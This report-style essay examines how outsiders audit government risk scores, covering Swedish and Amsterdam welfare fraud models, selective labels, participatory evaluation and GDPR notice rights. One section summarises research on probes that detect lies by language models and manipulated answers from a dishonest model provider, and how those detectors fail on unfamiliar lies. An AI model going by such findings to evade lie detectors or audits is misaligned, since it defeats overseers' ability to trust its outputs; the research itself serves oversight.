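In Sweden, by contrast, the reporters had outcomes but no model. The Social Insurance Agency refused their requests for three years, including one for figures it had already published in its annual reports. But a separate supervisory body that had studied one of the agency's models in 2018 released the data when asked. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 over a benefit for parents who stay at home with a sick child. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

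Those 1,047 cases make it possible to calculate error rates. They show roughly what share of each group had made no mistake in their application, and the other cases show how many such people the model flagged anyway. In the table, a figure of 2 means the first group's rate is twice the second's.

| Groups compared | Chance of being flagged | Chance of being flagged without having made a mistake | Share of flags that were right |
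|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a degree | 3.3 | 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | 3 | 1.09 |

Women fared badly on every measure, although in the random sample they had made no more mistakes than men. The figures for people with a foreign background are harder to judge. The model's flags were more often right about them than about other people, but it also flagged blameless people from this group 2.4 times as often. More data would not settle which of these two measures should count.

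The verdict here depended on the choice of standard. The model passed when the reporters applied the agency's own fairness procedure to the data. They calculated that a model could pass the first step of that procedure while selecting nearly four times as many women as men.

The outcomes also depended on an official choice. In a random sample, caseworkers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of applications, but they did not examine whether the parent had meant to cheat. For its public estimates of fraud, the agency counted two or more wrongly paid days as intentional. Nearly a quarter of the faulty applications counted as fraud under that rule, but just over 6% would have if the agency had required four days.

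The supervisory body had concluded in 2018, without help from any parents, that the model failed on equal treatment. The agency rejected the finding and went on scoring parents for about seven more years. After the newspaper coverage of November 2024, Sweden's data protection authority opened an inspection in June 2025. The agency withdrew the system during the inspection, and according to Computer Weekly the authority then closed the case because the risks had ceased.

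### The cases nobody checked

Few authorities check people at random as Sweden did. Most investigate the people their score flags and learn nothing about the rest, so the score determines which outcomes they record. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives a good short account of it and credits the formal statement to work by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their colleagues in 2017. An evaluator wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that the suspicion is true of someone with data X. The records give only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among such people whom the authority decided to check.

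If its investigators are reliable, a fraud office can count its false positives, the people it wrongly flagged, but not the frauds it missed. Lenders have the reverse problem. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes, a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can count the bad loans it made but not the good borrowers it turned away.

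In the worked example, 2,000 true cases are hidden among the 9,892,100 people who were not flagged, or about one in 4,946. If the authority checked 10,000 of those people at random, it would expect to find two. It would have a 13% chance of finding none, and might then conclude that it had missed nobody. If it did find two, the 95% confidence interval for the number of missed cases would run from about 240 to 7,100, so the score could be catching anywhere from 53% to 97% of true cases. To estimate the number missed to within about 20%, the authority would have to check about 475,000 unflagged people, more than four times as many as it flags.

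Almost all of those checks would be on innocent people. At the invented cost of $50 in lost time per check, the 10,000 checks would do about $500,000 of harm to find two cases.

How much a random audit can find depends on the base rate. When a fifth of applications contain an error, as in Sweden, about 1,000 random checks turn up around 200 errors and measure the rate to within two or three percentage points. The same design would be nearly useless for terrorism at a border, because terrorists are so rare that 1,000 random checks would probably find none.

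Researchers have looked for easier ways around the problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between officials, since one officer might have checked a case that another let through. This works only under assumptions that the paper itself calls overly strong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact answers if two conditions hold. Among people with the same recorded data, the decision to check must be unrelated to whether the suspicion is true, and every kind of person must have some chance of a check. An officer who acts on something unrecorded, such as a nervous manner, breaks the first condition, and a strict threshold breaks the second because nobody below it can be checked.

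*Hidden Tails* (2026) assumes that the data will usually fit a range of answers. It calculates how wide that range is for the most serious risks and which further checks would narrow it most for their cost. This is probably the most useful approach for an authority that can afford only a few random checks, though the authority still has to make those checks.

### What access, data and computing power buy

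Operators often offer auditors a sample, a summary or synthetic data instead of the full, real data. Zaccour and colleagues tested how this affects audits. They trained models on real records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 people in New York's health insurance data, measured the racial gap in each model's predictions, then measured it again with worse data.

Summary tables were reliable when the numbers were large, even with random noise added to protect privacy. Small samples were unreliable. In the parole data, the true gap between Black and white people was 7 percentage points, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 showed a gap in the wrong direction. Synthetic data did worst and tended to hide the gap altogether.

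In Rotterdam, the reporters repeated their tests on synthetic records. In the raw comparison, men were slightly more likely to be flagged than women, the reverse of the result on real records. The comparison of altered copies still showed a penalty for women. This method tests how the model responds when one input changes, so the result depends less on whether the artificial people resemble the real population.

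In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied three of an auditor's resources: how far she could see into the model, how many questions she could ask it, and the size of the small neural network (the probe) she trained to do the audit. At the lowest level of access, she saw only the model's prediction, which is black-box access. Higher levels added the raw score and then the model's internal values, layer by layer, which is closer to white-box access.

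The researchers tried this on three tasks. To study fairness, they trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps between two groups, and had the probe estimate each gap from 4 to 100 answers. To study manipulation, they trained 1,500 classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer who answers a question with the model's answer to a different one, chosen to look plausible. To study lying, they used transcripts from four language models, which included lies they had instructed the models to tell.

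They measured the fairness audits by average error and the other two tasks by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Seeing further into the model | More data | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 | Cut it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
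| Detecting manipulated answers | Raised AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helped up to about 100 questions per model | Rarely helped |
| Detecting lies | The first internal layer added 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it | Added at most 0.035 |

An auditor can estimate a gap from the model's outputs alone, and can make up for a lack of internal access by asking more questions. That doesn't work for checking whether the outputs are genuine, because the probe did no better than chance when given only predictions, however much data it had. In the lie-detection task, more data partly made up for the lack of access. AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one internal layer.

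The lie detectors' average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were absent from their training, and for one kind it was close to 0.5 on two of the models. Training on more transcripts often made this worse, probably because the detectors learned the peculiarities of the lies they had seen.

These numbers are at best a rough guide to a system like Rotterdam's. The classifiers had five inputs instead of 315, and the researchers could train their probes on more than a thousand models whose true answers they knew, which no real auditor has. The broad pattern seems likely to hold, though. A regulator who wants to know whether a score burdens one group more needs only a large set of records and outputs, but one who distrusts the operator needs access to the model's internals.

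### When the audited body rigs the evidence

Auditors have reason to be distrustful. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reuters investigation of Meta, whose public advertising library lets regulators search for fraudulent advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were searching for, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. The library then looked free of scams to the regulators, although Meta had not introduced any systematic screening.

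The operator of a risk score can mislead an auditor by handing over a biased sample, giving innocent-sounding explanations for its decisions, or answering the auditor's questions differently from real cases. It can also pick a favourable test, and *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) warns that companies may audit only the measures on which they do well. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that most defences assume the auditor is honest, and studies what happens when one of several auditors secretly works for the operator.

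Very little cheating is enough. Suppose an auditor asks for decisions on 400 people, half from each group, and will fail the model if the gap between the groups' rates is above some limit. Godinot and colleagues show that the operator must change at least this many answers to pass:

(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

If the model is over the limit by one percentage point, that is 0.01 × 200, or two answers out of 400.

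An auditor can plant questions whose true answers she already knows. Suppose she plants k questions, each with probability q of going unrecognised, and the operator changes m answers out of n. Her chance of catching the operator is then 1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k. With five planted questions, q = 0.8 and two changed answers out of 400, that is about 2%.

Godinot and colleagues improve the auditor's odds by hiding her questions. The operator must first commit to answers for a larger set of people, say 2,000. The auditor then reads 400 of those answers through a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval, which keeps the operator from learning which ones she read, so it has to make the whole set look fair. By the paper's formula, changing about 220 answers would give the operator a 95% chance of passing, and the same five planted questions would catch it about 37% of the time. The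 real chance of catching it is probably lower, because fewer than 220 changes might also be enough. In calculations on three real datasets, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but where one group was very small, the chance stayed low even with 50 planted questions. Other researchers would replace the questions with cryptographic proofs of fairness.

Auditors struggle to plant questions with known answers when the score is secret. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the true answers from the operator's public interface or from paid volunteers, but a border agency has no public interface, and a volunteer cannot tell how the agency would rate a traveller. The most natural independent evidence is what happened to real people. If a woman says that officers searched her on six trips in a row, and the agency tells the auditor that her record is "not flagged", either the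 searches were a coincidence or the agency lied. So the people scored can help even with an audit designed to do without them, because they have evidence that the operator did not supply.

### What the records leave open

If the US border agency gave an honest auditor everything it held on ATS, she could establish whether the system flagged some nationalities more than others. She could also use the reporters' method from Rotterdam to find out whether a meal order changed a passenger's rating, and count from officers' reports how many searches had found something. She could not tell how many dangerous travellers the system had let through, because random checks would find almost none of them.

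She would also have to take the officers' word for what they found, and Michigan's reversals show that this can make a system look much better than it is. She could not determine from records whether a meal order should count against anyone, or how much inconvenience to innocent people one correct flag justifies.

Such an audit also needs someone to request it and someone to agree. A general request, like those the reporters sent across Europe, can cover a system that no outsider suspects exists. But of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them this level of access.

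## Can others take part in the evaluation on behalf of the people scored?

An auditor with the border agency's records could find out whether a meal order raised a traveller's rating, but not whether it should have. Any traveller might have a view on that, so an authority or a campaign group could ask a few people to judge the system on behalf of everyone else. This is participatory evaluation, in which affected people, or people standing in for them, help set the questions or judge the results. Most of the evidence on it comes from systems whose operators were willing to discuss them, plus one survey about a system that the law keeps secret.

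### What each form of participation decides

| Form | Who takes part | What they decide | Can they stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client council | People who use a service, and their advocates | What advice to give on the authority's plans | No, unless the authority has promised to follow the advice |
| Citizens' jury | A small group of the public, often chosen by lot, who hear evidence | A verdict on a question that somebody else has usually set | Rarely |
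| Community-led audit | Affected people or campaigners | What to test and what counts as a failure | No, but they can publish or sue |
| Survey | A sample of the public | Nothing, because the researchers interpret the answers | No |
| Design workshop | People with a stake in the system | Part of the rule itself | Only if the organisers let them reject the project |

Projects that let affected people examine a finished system seem to be rare. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects, including only those whose public documents showed that people could influence decisions. Six were participatory audits and six were public consultations. People helped to define the problem in 85 projects and to develop the model in nine. The catalogue is not exhaustive, since Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and a secret system could not have qualified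 for it.

Design workshops give participants the most control over the rule. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each built a small model of how they would choose where a donation goes. For every donation, each model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule. If 100 organisations could take the food, each model's first choice gets 99 points, its second gets 98 and so on down to zero. The system recommends to the charity's staff the organisation with the most points in total.

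Participants trusted the result and thought it fair. On past data, it spread donations more equitably than the charity's human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the managers made decisions.

Even here, though, the people with most at stake took part only through others. According to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, the voters were a few dozen representatives of donor and recipient organisations, volunteers and employees. A food pantry's manager spoke for the people who eat the food. That is probably good enough for deciding which pantry gets a donation, because the manager and the diners want much the same thing. It matters much more who speaks for a benefit claimant, because the claimant and the fraud office want different things.

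### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department tried harder than most authorities to involve the people it meant to score. In 2019 it began to design Smart Check, a model for choosing which benefit applications to investigate. Caseworkers made that choice at the time, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from start to finish. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and save €2.4 million a year.

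Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender and nationality, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so that staff could see which facts had raised a score. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Every application scoring above 0.56 went to the investigations department.

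The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council did not. This was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and their advocates. In late 2021 the Smart Check team showed the council the data, the variables and an early bias analysis, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. Its reasons, as the city's research website openresearch.amsterdam reports them, were that:

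- treating year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory;
- processing so much personal data to catch a small share of irregular applications was disproportionate (the council's letter put fraud at about 3% of applications);
- the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

Only the complaint about year of birth concerned the design of the model, and the city dealt with it by removing age and other variables. The other two objections would apply even to a score that never made a mistake, so no improvement to the model could have met them. The city carried on, and the council took no further part. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, thought the council as a whole would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system.

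In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few authorities do before they adopt a model, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

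How unfair the model looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the city's first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
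| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last. City officials chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice is reasonable, but it is a judgement about who should bear the burden of mistakes, and benefit recipients are at least as well placed to make it as data scientists.

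To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. It gave applications that deserved investigation less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the nationality was Western. It did the reverse for applications that did not deserve investigation. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents, whom the city had not tried to help.

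The pilot ran from April to August 2023, according to the city, and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, it mostly increased the number of investigations, and the chance that a flag was right barely changed compared with the caseworkers' choices. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. The extra investigations were probably due partly to the training data. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people, and a model trained on such data overestimates how many people should be investigated. A higher threshold could have corrected that, but not the new bias.

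According to the city's own, more favorable account on openresearch.amsterdam, Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about performance is hard to accept because, as Lighthouse Reports points out, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare it with.

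The city has a stronger case for calling the bias analysis inconclusive, because 1,600 applications is a small sample. If, hypothetically, half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 160 people, a gap of 22% would mean 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and he wanted about 12 more months of testing.

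He didn't get them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had argued that reweighting might fix the average for migrants but still leave migrant women, or those in certain districts, worse off. In early November 2023 he recommended ending the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped it. Groot Wassink said afterwards that he could not have justified a pilot that showed the algorithm to be heavily biased. The elected city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

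The evidence supports a more modest role for citizen participation than the crucial one Openresearch.amsterdam credits it with. The Participation Council changed which variables the model used, but the pilot began about a year after the council had asked the city to stop. The official who ended the pilot, 20 months after that request, cited the bias found in it. The council's letter may have made it politically easier for him to end it.

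Stopping Smart Check also did not end the bias, because the city went back to its caseworkers, whose choices its own tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. This did not surprise Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council who had helped found a group for women on welfare. She told the reporters that the council had always called the old process discriminatory.

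### Asking the public about a system it cannot see

The city described Smart Check in the Dutch algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems that authorities use. Air passengers in the European Union know far less about how they are screened. EU law requires authorities to check their booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Finnish law keeps the workings of the country's screening software secret, and EU countries do not have to report how often their systems are wrong. Most passengers are unaware of the screening, and those the system flags will not find out unless officers stop them.

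Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, therefore asked the Finnish public about an imaginary system that flags criminals among passengers. In April 2023, a market research company surveyed 1,550 adults, matched to the population by age, gender and region. It randomly assigned 772 of them to questions about flights and 778 to the same questions about ferries. Each person read about a trip with 200 passengers, on which the system had correctly flagged between zero and four criminals and wrongly flagged between one and 30 innocent people. The police had gone through the innocent passengers' personal information, cleared them and let them board without their ever knowing. Respondents then chose between putting the identification of criminals first, even if that meant more false alarms, and putting innocent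 passengers' privacy first, even if that meant fewer alerts about criminals.

The researchers turned each answer into a range. Someone who saw ten false alarms and chose security would presumably accept more than ten, so her limit lay between ten and 200. If she chose privacy, her limit was below ten. The researchers then used a regression on these ranges to estimate the typical limit.

| Number of false alarms per 200 passengers | Everyone | Men | Women |
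|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 25.8 | 22.9 | 29.4 |
| Ferries | 22.1 | 19.4 | 24.9 |

These limits are high. In the worked example, a system that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people would raise about two false alarms per 200 passengers. The researchers calculate that screening passengers on flights into and out of the EU at roughly the rate Finns accepted would mean about 140,000 manual checks a day. Over a year, that is about 100 times the 500,000 false alarms that earlier work predicted for the real system, assuming it is 99.9% accurate.

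But the regression uses the logarithm of the limit, so 25.8 is an estimate of the median. At that point, a false positive rate of 13%, only about half of the respondents would still put security first. The estimate is also close to 30, the highest number that any respondent saw, so it depends heavily on the researchers' assumption about how limits are distributed above 30. The difference between flights and ferries is more reliable, because respondents were randomly assigned to answer about one or the other.

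The number of criminals caught had no detectable effect on the answers. Respondents who read that the system had caught nobody were about as tolerant as those who read that it had caught four. If they had been weighing harms against benefits, the number caught should have mattered. They may instead have been expressing a general preference for security, or trust in the police, which is high in Finland.

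The story also presented false alarms in their mildest form. The police cleared every innocent passenger and none missed a flight, so the example left out the wrongly confirmed cases that were common in Michigan. It also didn't describe the same passengers setting off the alarm on trip after trip. Wernick and colleagues suspect that respondents thought of false alarms as something that happens to other people, and many of them were probably right. Only 2.1% of the sample, about 33 people, described themselves as belonging to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. A sample can closely match the population and still include very few of the people who would bear most of the mistakes.

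The survey gives a rough idea of how many false alarms the public would tolerate from a system that worked as described. To judge the real system, someone would have to compare that limit with the actual number of false alarms, which the authorities do not publish.

### Standing in for people who do not know

People usually choose their representatives, tell them what they want and replace them if they do badly. Someone who doesn't know that an authority scores her can't do any of this, so anyone who speaks for her is either self-appointed or appointed by the authority.

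Every air passenger is scored, so any dozen of them could represent the rest on questions that affect all passengers alike, such as how long to keep their data. A group that small is unlikely to represent the people affected by mistakes, who are few. In the worked example the score wrongly flags 99,900 of 10,000,000 people. A jury of 12 chosen by lot has about an 11% chance of including even one of them, and she would not know that she had been wrongly flagged. The authority has a list of the people it flagged and could invite them, but it would have to tell them why.

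Authorities can also turn to professionals. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports a study that brought together municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups to examine a city's system through its entry in an algorithm register. The researchers chose the outsiders for their knowledge of how such systems are governed and how they affect citizens. Three of the study's five stages familiarised participants with the methods and materials before they mapped the system, which suggests that even experts need considerable preparation. Rotterdam set up an algorithm advisory council, the Algoritmeadviesraad, in 2022 and filled it with academic experts. Such people may spot a flawed fairness test faster than benefit recipients would, but they are less likely to have had an investigator visit their home.

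A panel that evaluates a secret system must keep the secret too, which limits what it can do. Suppose the US border agency had shown the Automated Targeting System (ATS) to 12 travellers in 2003 and sworn them to silence. They could have objected to the rule about meal orders, but they could not have asked other travellers whether officers kept stopping them, or checked the agency's claims with an outside expert. If the agency had ignored their objection, they could have complained only to the agency or to whoever supervised it. Security-cleared lawyers in secret court cases face a similar restriction. In Amsterdam, by contrast, van der Vliet kept her papers on Smart Check and showed them to reporters.

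A panel could be allowed to publish its verdict, or an error rate, without revealing the rule. Travellers would then know that the system existed, so it would no longer be a deep secret. Revealing that may be the most useful thing the panel could do, whatever its verdict. A panel that has to hide its own existence can improve a system, but it can't give the public any reason to trust that system.

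Power matters as much as information. The Participation Council could only advise, and it ceased to exist in 2024. The elected city council had real authority over Smart Check, but its members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues argue in *Power to the People* (2022) that participation cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the state enforces the law by coercion. Citizens have rights that officials must answer to, whereas participants have only what the organisers choose to give them. On this view, a border or welfare authority that wants real approval for a secret score would need to get it from a legislature.

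### Participation as cover

Consulting people can make a system look legitimate without changing it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* and distinguish three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people supply data or labour that improves a system, often without knowing it. In participation as consultation, designers ask for people's views in short, occasional sessions. In participation as justice, designers and the community form a long-term partnership that benefits both. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) adds that the community then shares the decision on whether to build the model.

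By this classification, people with secret scores already participate, but only as workers. Smart Check was trained on 3,400 investigations of real people, who thereby helped to build a tool for investigating others. Sloane and colleagues want people who do such work to be able to consent, opt out and be paid, none of which a secret system can offer. They also warn that when cities require workshops for planning approval, the workshops can become performances in which experts ignore what people tell them.

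Birhane and colleagues share much of this worry. They quote a French poster from 1968 that conjugates "participate" in every person except the last, which reads "they profit". They add that the people organisers leave out are typically the worst off, such as those who cannot read well or have no time to attend. Still, they defend participation as a tool with specific uses. They deny that merely supplying data counts as participation, since a person has to know that she is participating. If they are right, the 3,400 people did not participate in Smart Check, and the city could not have claimed their involvement as support.

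*From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) offers a more practical reply. It treats unequal power as something to manage throughout a project, and it studies brokers, the go-betweens who bring developers and participants together. In Amsterdam, the team that wanted to build Smart Check also explained it to the council, so the council had nobody independent to help it ask for what the team had not thought to show.

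Refusing can also be a form of participation. Birhane and colleagues give the example of Māori communities in New Zealand who recorded 300 hours of their language and then kept the recordings from companies. The Participation Council did something similar when it said no to Smart Check in a letter. After that, the city could not credibly present Smart Check as a project that benefit recipients supported.

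The public record was less complete. The entry for Smart Check in the Dutch register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists the city's impact assessments but not the council's advice. In September 2025, two years after the model went out of use, it still included the city's claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do and is better at choosing whom to investigate. A reader who relied on the register would not learn that the benefit recipients had objected or that the pilot had gone badly. If the score were secret, there would be no letter for reporters to find, and the authority could say it had consulted the people affected without anyone being able to check their answers.

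### What a stand-in knows

A stand-in who has lived under a similar system can supply much of what the scored person knows. She can point out innocent reasons for suspicious patterns. Smart Check counted the addresses on an applicant's file, and someone who has spent a year on friends' sofas could explain why a poor person might have several. She can describe the harm an investigation can do, such as rent going unpaid while a benefit is on hold. She may also know about problems that nobody has measured, as van der Vliet apparently did with the caseworkers.

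A former claimant knows the common cases, but she may not have heard of the unusual reason that explains a particular file. Her own experience may also be out of date or worse than most people's. An authority can reduce these problems by asking many former claimants and checking what they say against its records.

The authority cannot get the facts of an individual case from a council. No council member can say whether a stranger's recorded wage is wrong, in which fortnight she earned it, or whether she meant to mislead when she filled in the form. The authority has to ask her, which means telling her that it has a file on her.

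## When does the law require telling people that they are scored?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data since 2018, requires an authority that builds a file on someone to tell that person, unless an exception applies. The United States has no such general duty. American law mostly requires notice only after someone has lost something, such as a loan or a job, because of a report on them.

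The evidence here consists of statutes, draft laws and a few court rulings, nearly all about credit or work. It shows operators' legal duties to the people they score, but not how many people learn of a score as a result.

### One claimant's path through the GDPR

Suppose a woman applies to her city for housing benefit. The welfare office combines her form with records from the tax authority and the vehicle register, and a model gives her a fraud score without her knowledge.

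She supplied the form herself, so Article 13 applies to it. When the office collects the form, it must tell her who it is, what it will use her data for and on what legal basis, who else will receive the data, how long it will keep them and what rights she has. If it later wants to use the data for something new, it must tell her first. A page attached to the form can do most of this, and a phrase like "to prevent misuse of benefits" might be enough to state the purpose. The article requires the office to mention automated decisions only if Article 22 covers them. Under one of the GDPR's recitals (explanatory passages that guide judges but are not binding by themselves), people should also know that an organisation is profiling them, meaning that it evaluates them by computer, and what the consequences are. An office that follows only the wording of the article might therefore not mention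 the score.

The tax and vehicle records come from other bodies, so they fall under Article 14. This is the article that matters most for someone who suspects nothing, because she had no part in handing the records over. The office must give her much the same information within a month, along with the kinds of data it obtained and where they came from. Article 14(5) lifts the duty in four situations:

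- she already has the information;
- telling her would be impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the aims of the processing;
- a law expressly provides for the office to obtain or pass on the data, and protects her interests;
- a legal duty of professional secrecy covers the data.

A fraud office would most naturally argue that telling people they are scored would impair its aims. It would then have to protect them in some other way, such as publishing the information it did not send them. If it did publish that information, anyone who looked could find out that the system existed.

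In a 2015 Romanian case under the GDPR's predecessor, the tax authority had passed self-employed people's declared incomes to the health insurance fund, which then billed them for arrears. Neither body had told them about the transfer. An agreement between the two bodies set out the details but had not been officially published, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that it could not replace a law. Authorities can be exempt from informing people when an express law provides for the processing, and in a 2024 Hungarian case about Covid immunity certificates, the Court ruled that this exception can also cover data that an authority generates itself. A fraud score is such data, so if a statute provides for the scoring and has proper safeguards, the office may not have to tell the claimant.

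Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person ask any organisation whether it holds data about her and get a copy, normally free and within a month. A score attached to her name is personal data, so the copy should include it. She doesn't need to suspect a score or give a reason, and can ask the welfare office, for example, for everything it has on her. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a German dentist owed a patient a free copy of the patient's records, although the patient wanted them for a malpractice claim. But someone who suspects nothing has little reason to ask, and she would have to pick the right organisation.

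Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An operator can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. An operator that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human review, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The welfare office would probably argue that Article 22 does not apply because an investigator reads each flagged file before anything happens to the claimant.

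| Step | What the operator owes | Would a claimant who suspects nothing learn of the score? |
|---|---|---|
| She supplies data (Art. 13) | A notice when it collects them | Perhaps, if the notice mentions profiling and she reads it |
| Other bodies supply data (Art. 14) | A notice within a month | Perhaps, but fraud offices can often use an exception |
| She makes an access request (Art. 15) | A copy of her data, including the score | Yes, but she has to ask |
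| A computer decides alone (Art. 22) | Safeguards, and an account of the logic under Arts. 13 to 15 | Probably not, if an official has the last word |
| National law restricts her rights (Art. 23) | Whatever that law leaves in place | Probably not |

### When the score is itself the decision

Until December 2023, a company that only calculated scores could argue that it made no decisions about the people it scored. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to a person identified in court papers as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said the lender had made the decision.

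The Court of Justice disagreed. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, provided that someone else "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan. The Court also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender made a decision, because the duty to explain would then fall on the lender, which could not give OQ an explanation, rather than on SCHUFA, which could.

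For government scores, the ruling weakens the defence that an official always makes the final decision. Rotterdam, for example, referred people in the top tenth of scores for investigation, so its model's scores largely determined whom investigators would check. It is less clear whether being investigated is a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply. The Dutch court that struck down SyRI in 2020 thought a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, but it left open whether Article 22 applied. The ruling also does little for people with good scores, since getting a loan gives a customer no reason to ask how the bank rated her.

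### What an explanation must contain

In February 2025, the Court considered what explanations must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a person known as CK because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company, had automatically rated CK's finances as too weak. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that rating.

The Court ruled that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company might meet this requirement by showing how much the result would have changed if the data had been different.

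In computer science, a counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have changed a decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of telling a rejected applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been 50 or younger. Górski thinks that such technical explanations often fail consumers, and that lenders also owe them a legal justification. A passenger who learned that a different meal would have lowered her rating under the Automated Targeting System (ATS) would still have no reason to accept that meals should count.

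Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. Under the ruling, an operator that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the person's interest in access against the operator's interest in secrecy case by case. Austrian law had in principle denied access wherever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that a country cannot settle that balance in advance. The authority or court can therefore examine the scoring rule even if the person scored never sees it.

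OQ and CK both learned from a company's refusal that a score mattered. Neither ruling requires operators to volunteer information to people who haven't noticed a problem, beyond what Articles 13 and 14 already require.

### Laws that switch the duties off

Article 23 allows the EU and its member states to restrict all these rights by legislation, if the restrictions are necessary and proportionate. The permitted aims include public security, the prevention of crime, and important economic interests such as taxation and social security, so they cover most of the reasons governments score people. The legislation should provide for telling people about the restriction, unless that would defeat its purpose.

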